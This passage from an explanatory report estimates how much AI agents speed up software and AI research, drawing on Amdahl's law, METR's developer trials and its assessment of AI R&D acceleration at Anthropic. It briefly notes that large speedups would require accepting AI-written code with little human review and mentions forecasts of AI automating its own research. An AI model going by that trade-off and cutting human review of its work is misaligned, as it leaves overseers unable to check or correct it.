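GPT-4o is the fastest of the four models and the only one that makes the work slower overall. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per task, so making it ten times faster would save 4 minutes out of roughly 360. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even if GPT-5's work were always good enough, the time needed to review it would limit the speedup to a factor of 3.6.

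These figures probably understate how much time GPT-5 could save. A model's work counts as a success only if it beats an experienced professional's, and when GPT-5's work lost, experts most often rated it acceptable but worse. Many people would use or repair such work instead of starting again. The calculation also leaves out the time companies spend reviewing human work. On the other hand, it doesn't include the damage from serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

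Newer models would win more often, but review time may fall more slowly than their error rates. Lijo models checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above κ ÷ (c − R), where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an error, c is the number of minutes lost if one is missed, and R is now the number of minutes needed to fix one. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is 0.85%. Well above this threshold, a tenfold drop in the error rate saves only about 11.5 minutes of checking per task. Below it, people should stop checking, but to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is that low, they would need to check 352 pieces of its work without finding an error. Lijo has tested parts of this model only on AI reviewers, so human checking may follow a different pattern.

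### From one task to a whole job

Most jobs include work that nobody hands to an agent. If f is the share of the original working time that people hand over and s is the speed ratio on that share, then:

speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives these speedups:

| Share handed over | s = 5 | s = 50 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
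| 50% | 1.67 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 8.47 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.81 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 100% | 5 | 50 | none |

When people hand over half of a job to an agent that works ten times as fast as they do, the whole job is done only about 1.8 times as fast. With the ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example, it is done only 1.2 times as fast. The speed ratio s should also include the time spent on retries and checking.

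Benchmarks don't measure most of what goes into this formula. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa says that to turn time horizons into a research speedup, researchers would need to know how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths and AIs with different horizons. He suggests getting these times from screen recordings or from the logs of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

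METR used a similar argument in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which considered, among other dangers, AI making researchers more than ten times as fast. METR argued that reviewing, correcting and fully understanding an AI's code probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If so, s stays below 10 even when the agent writes the code instantly. A tenfold speedup would therefore require close to full automation of engineering, with very little human oversight. The argument doesn't rule out speedups of two or three, and a company could exceed the limit by accepting code nobody has read closely.

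### Trials with developers

Randomised trials directly measure AI's overall effect on how long work takes. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time had time horizons of about an hour.

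This result is compatible with agents being several times faster than baseliners. The developers knew their projects well, and METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors showed how much faster that can make people. The developers' times also included prompting the AI and handling its output. Lijo reanalysed the trial's 246 tasks and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the method of averaging the times. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the data only narrow the share of tasks on which AI helped to between 3% and 82%.

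In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI cut task times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the real speedup was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this problem worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across all the tasks in the trial and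 12% on those the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The missing tasks therefore probably hid some of the speedup, but a trial can't measure an effect on tasks that nobody submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions "material acceleration" from recent models, a claim that relies more on this reasoning than on the measured times.

Running several agents at once also makes task times hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks and finishes all of them after 90 minutes. Timing each task separately would give 90 minutes per task, even though the developer spent an average of 30 minutes on each. If each task would also have taken 90 minutes by hand, the trial would show no speedup, although the developer's output had tripled.

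People also take on different work when agents make it faster to do. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team. If an agent helps someone build a dashboard in one hour instead of 20, the speedup on that task is 20x, but the dashboard may be worth very little if nobody would have built it by hand.

### Code and progress at Anthropic

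Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research this represents. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI had sped up nothing else. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

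Amdahl's law gives a lower figure because it assumes that research always needs code and other work in the same proportions. If that were true, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of useful code, because the other work would go no faster. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either researchers have changed how they work, for instance by running analyses they once couldn't justify coding, or much of the new code adds little.

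Kwa thinks some of the extra code adds little. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If the same is true at Anthropic, adjusting for it reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and his estimate of the increase in researcher output to about twofold. He also gives examples of barely useful code from METR, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. In a reply to Kwa's note, a commenter describes a similar experience: people test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. Kwa's central estimate is a factor of 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

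Even a correct estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers would overstate how much it speeds up the company's progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that raises the labour speedup to the power of 0.55 and the increase in computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7, and doubling the pace of research would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

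Anthropic's surveys gave higher figures. In March 2026, the median employee reported producing 4 times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the lack of basic information about the survey, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including its small sample and the way it framed its questions. There is good reason to distrust such answers, since the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a much lower outside estimate, that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 some months later.

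In the autumn, METR looked for the effect in how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

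METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, not with what its pace would be without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the speedup from AI is about 1.7.

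That matches Kwa's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence. Kwa's estimate compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021–2024, while METR's baseline includes months when Anthropic's staff already used AI heavily. Still, both estimates suggest that research has sped up far less than code output has grown.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a more cautious public account in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

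### Computing power and parallel agents

Waiting for experiments limits whole projects as well as single tasks. A ten-week project might involve five weeks of coding, one week of deciding what to try and four weeks of training runs. Agents that code 50 times as fast as people would cut it to 5.1 weeks. If they also made the decisions 50 times as fast, the project would still take 4.1 weeks, a 2.4-fold speedup. Shortening it much further would require faster hardware, smaller experiments or fewer of them. Running the experiments at the same time would also help if the team had enough chips.

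A team can also run many agents at once on separate tasks, but checking their work soon becomes the limit. In the example at the start of this section, an attempt takes 24 minutes and a check takes 15, so two agents already produce more than one person can review. That person can check four attempts an hour, of which two succeed, completing work that would take a human 4 hours. Halving the time per check would double that output, but making the agents ten times faster or adding more of them wouldn't change it.

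These limits may not slow progress soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Computing power also triples every year, according to Kwa. In Greenblatt's formula, this would multiply the pace of research by about 1.6 a year even if researchers became no more productive.

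### Speed in forecasts

Some forecasters give agent speed a much larger role because they are considering a later stage of automation. AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, includes high speed in its definition of a superhuman coder, so an AI that matched the best engineers but worked no faster would not qualify.

Amdahl's law supports this emphasis. When people hand over 99% of the work to agents, raising s from 5 to 50 lifts the speedup from 4.8 to 33.6. When they hand over everything, the speedup equals s. Faster agents can also shorten a project in which each step depends on the previous one, whereas a thousand agents working at human speed may finish it no sooner than one.

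But a superhuman coder automates only coding, and research also includes choosing experiments and waiting for their results. It is also very uncertain when such a coder will arrive. In METR's January note, Kwa points out that changing one parameter of the AI Futures model, which forecasts AI timelines, can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. The parameter controls how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, and there is little data on it.

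Mowshowitz argues that, based on METR's findings, progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that AI could be close to fully automating the company's research by the end of 2027. How much this would speed up research depends heavily on the exact share of work automated. If agents are 50 times as fast as people, automating 90% of the work gives a speedup of about 8.5 times, and automating 99% gives about 34 times.
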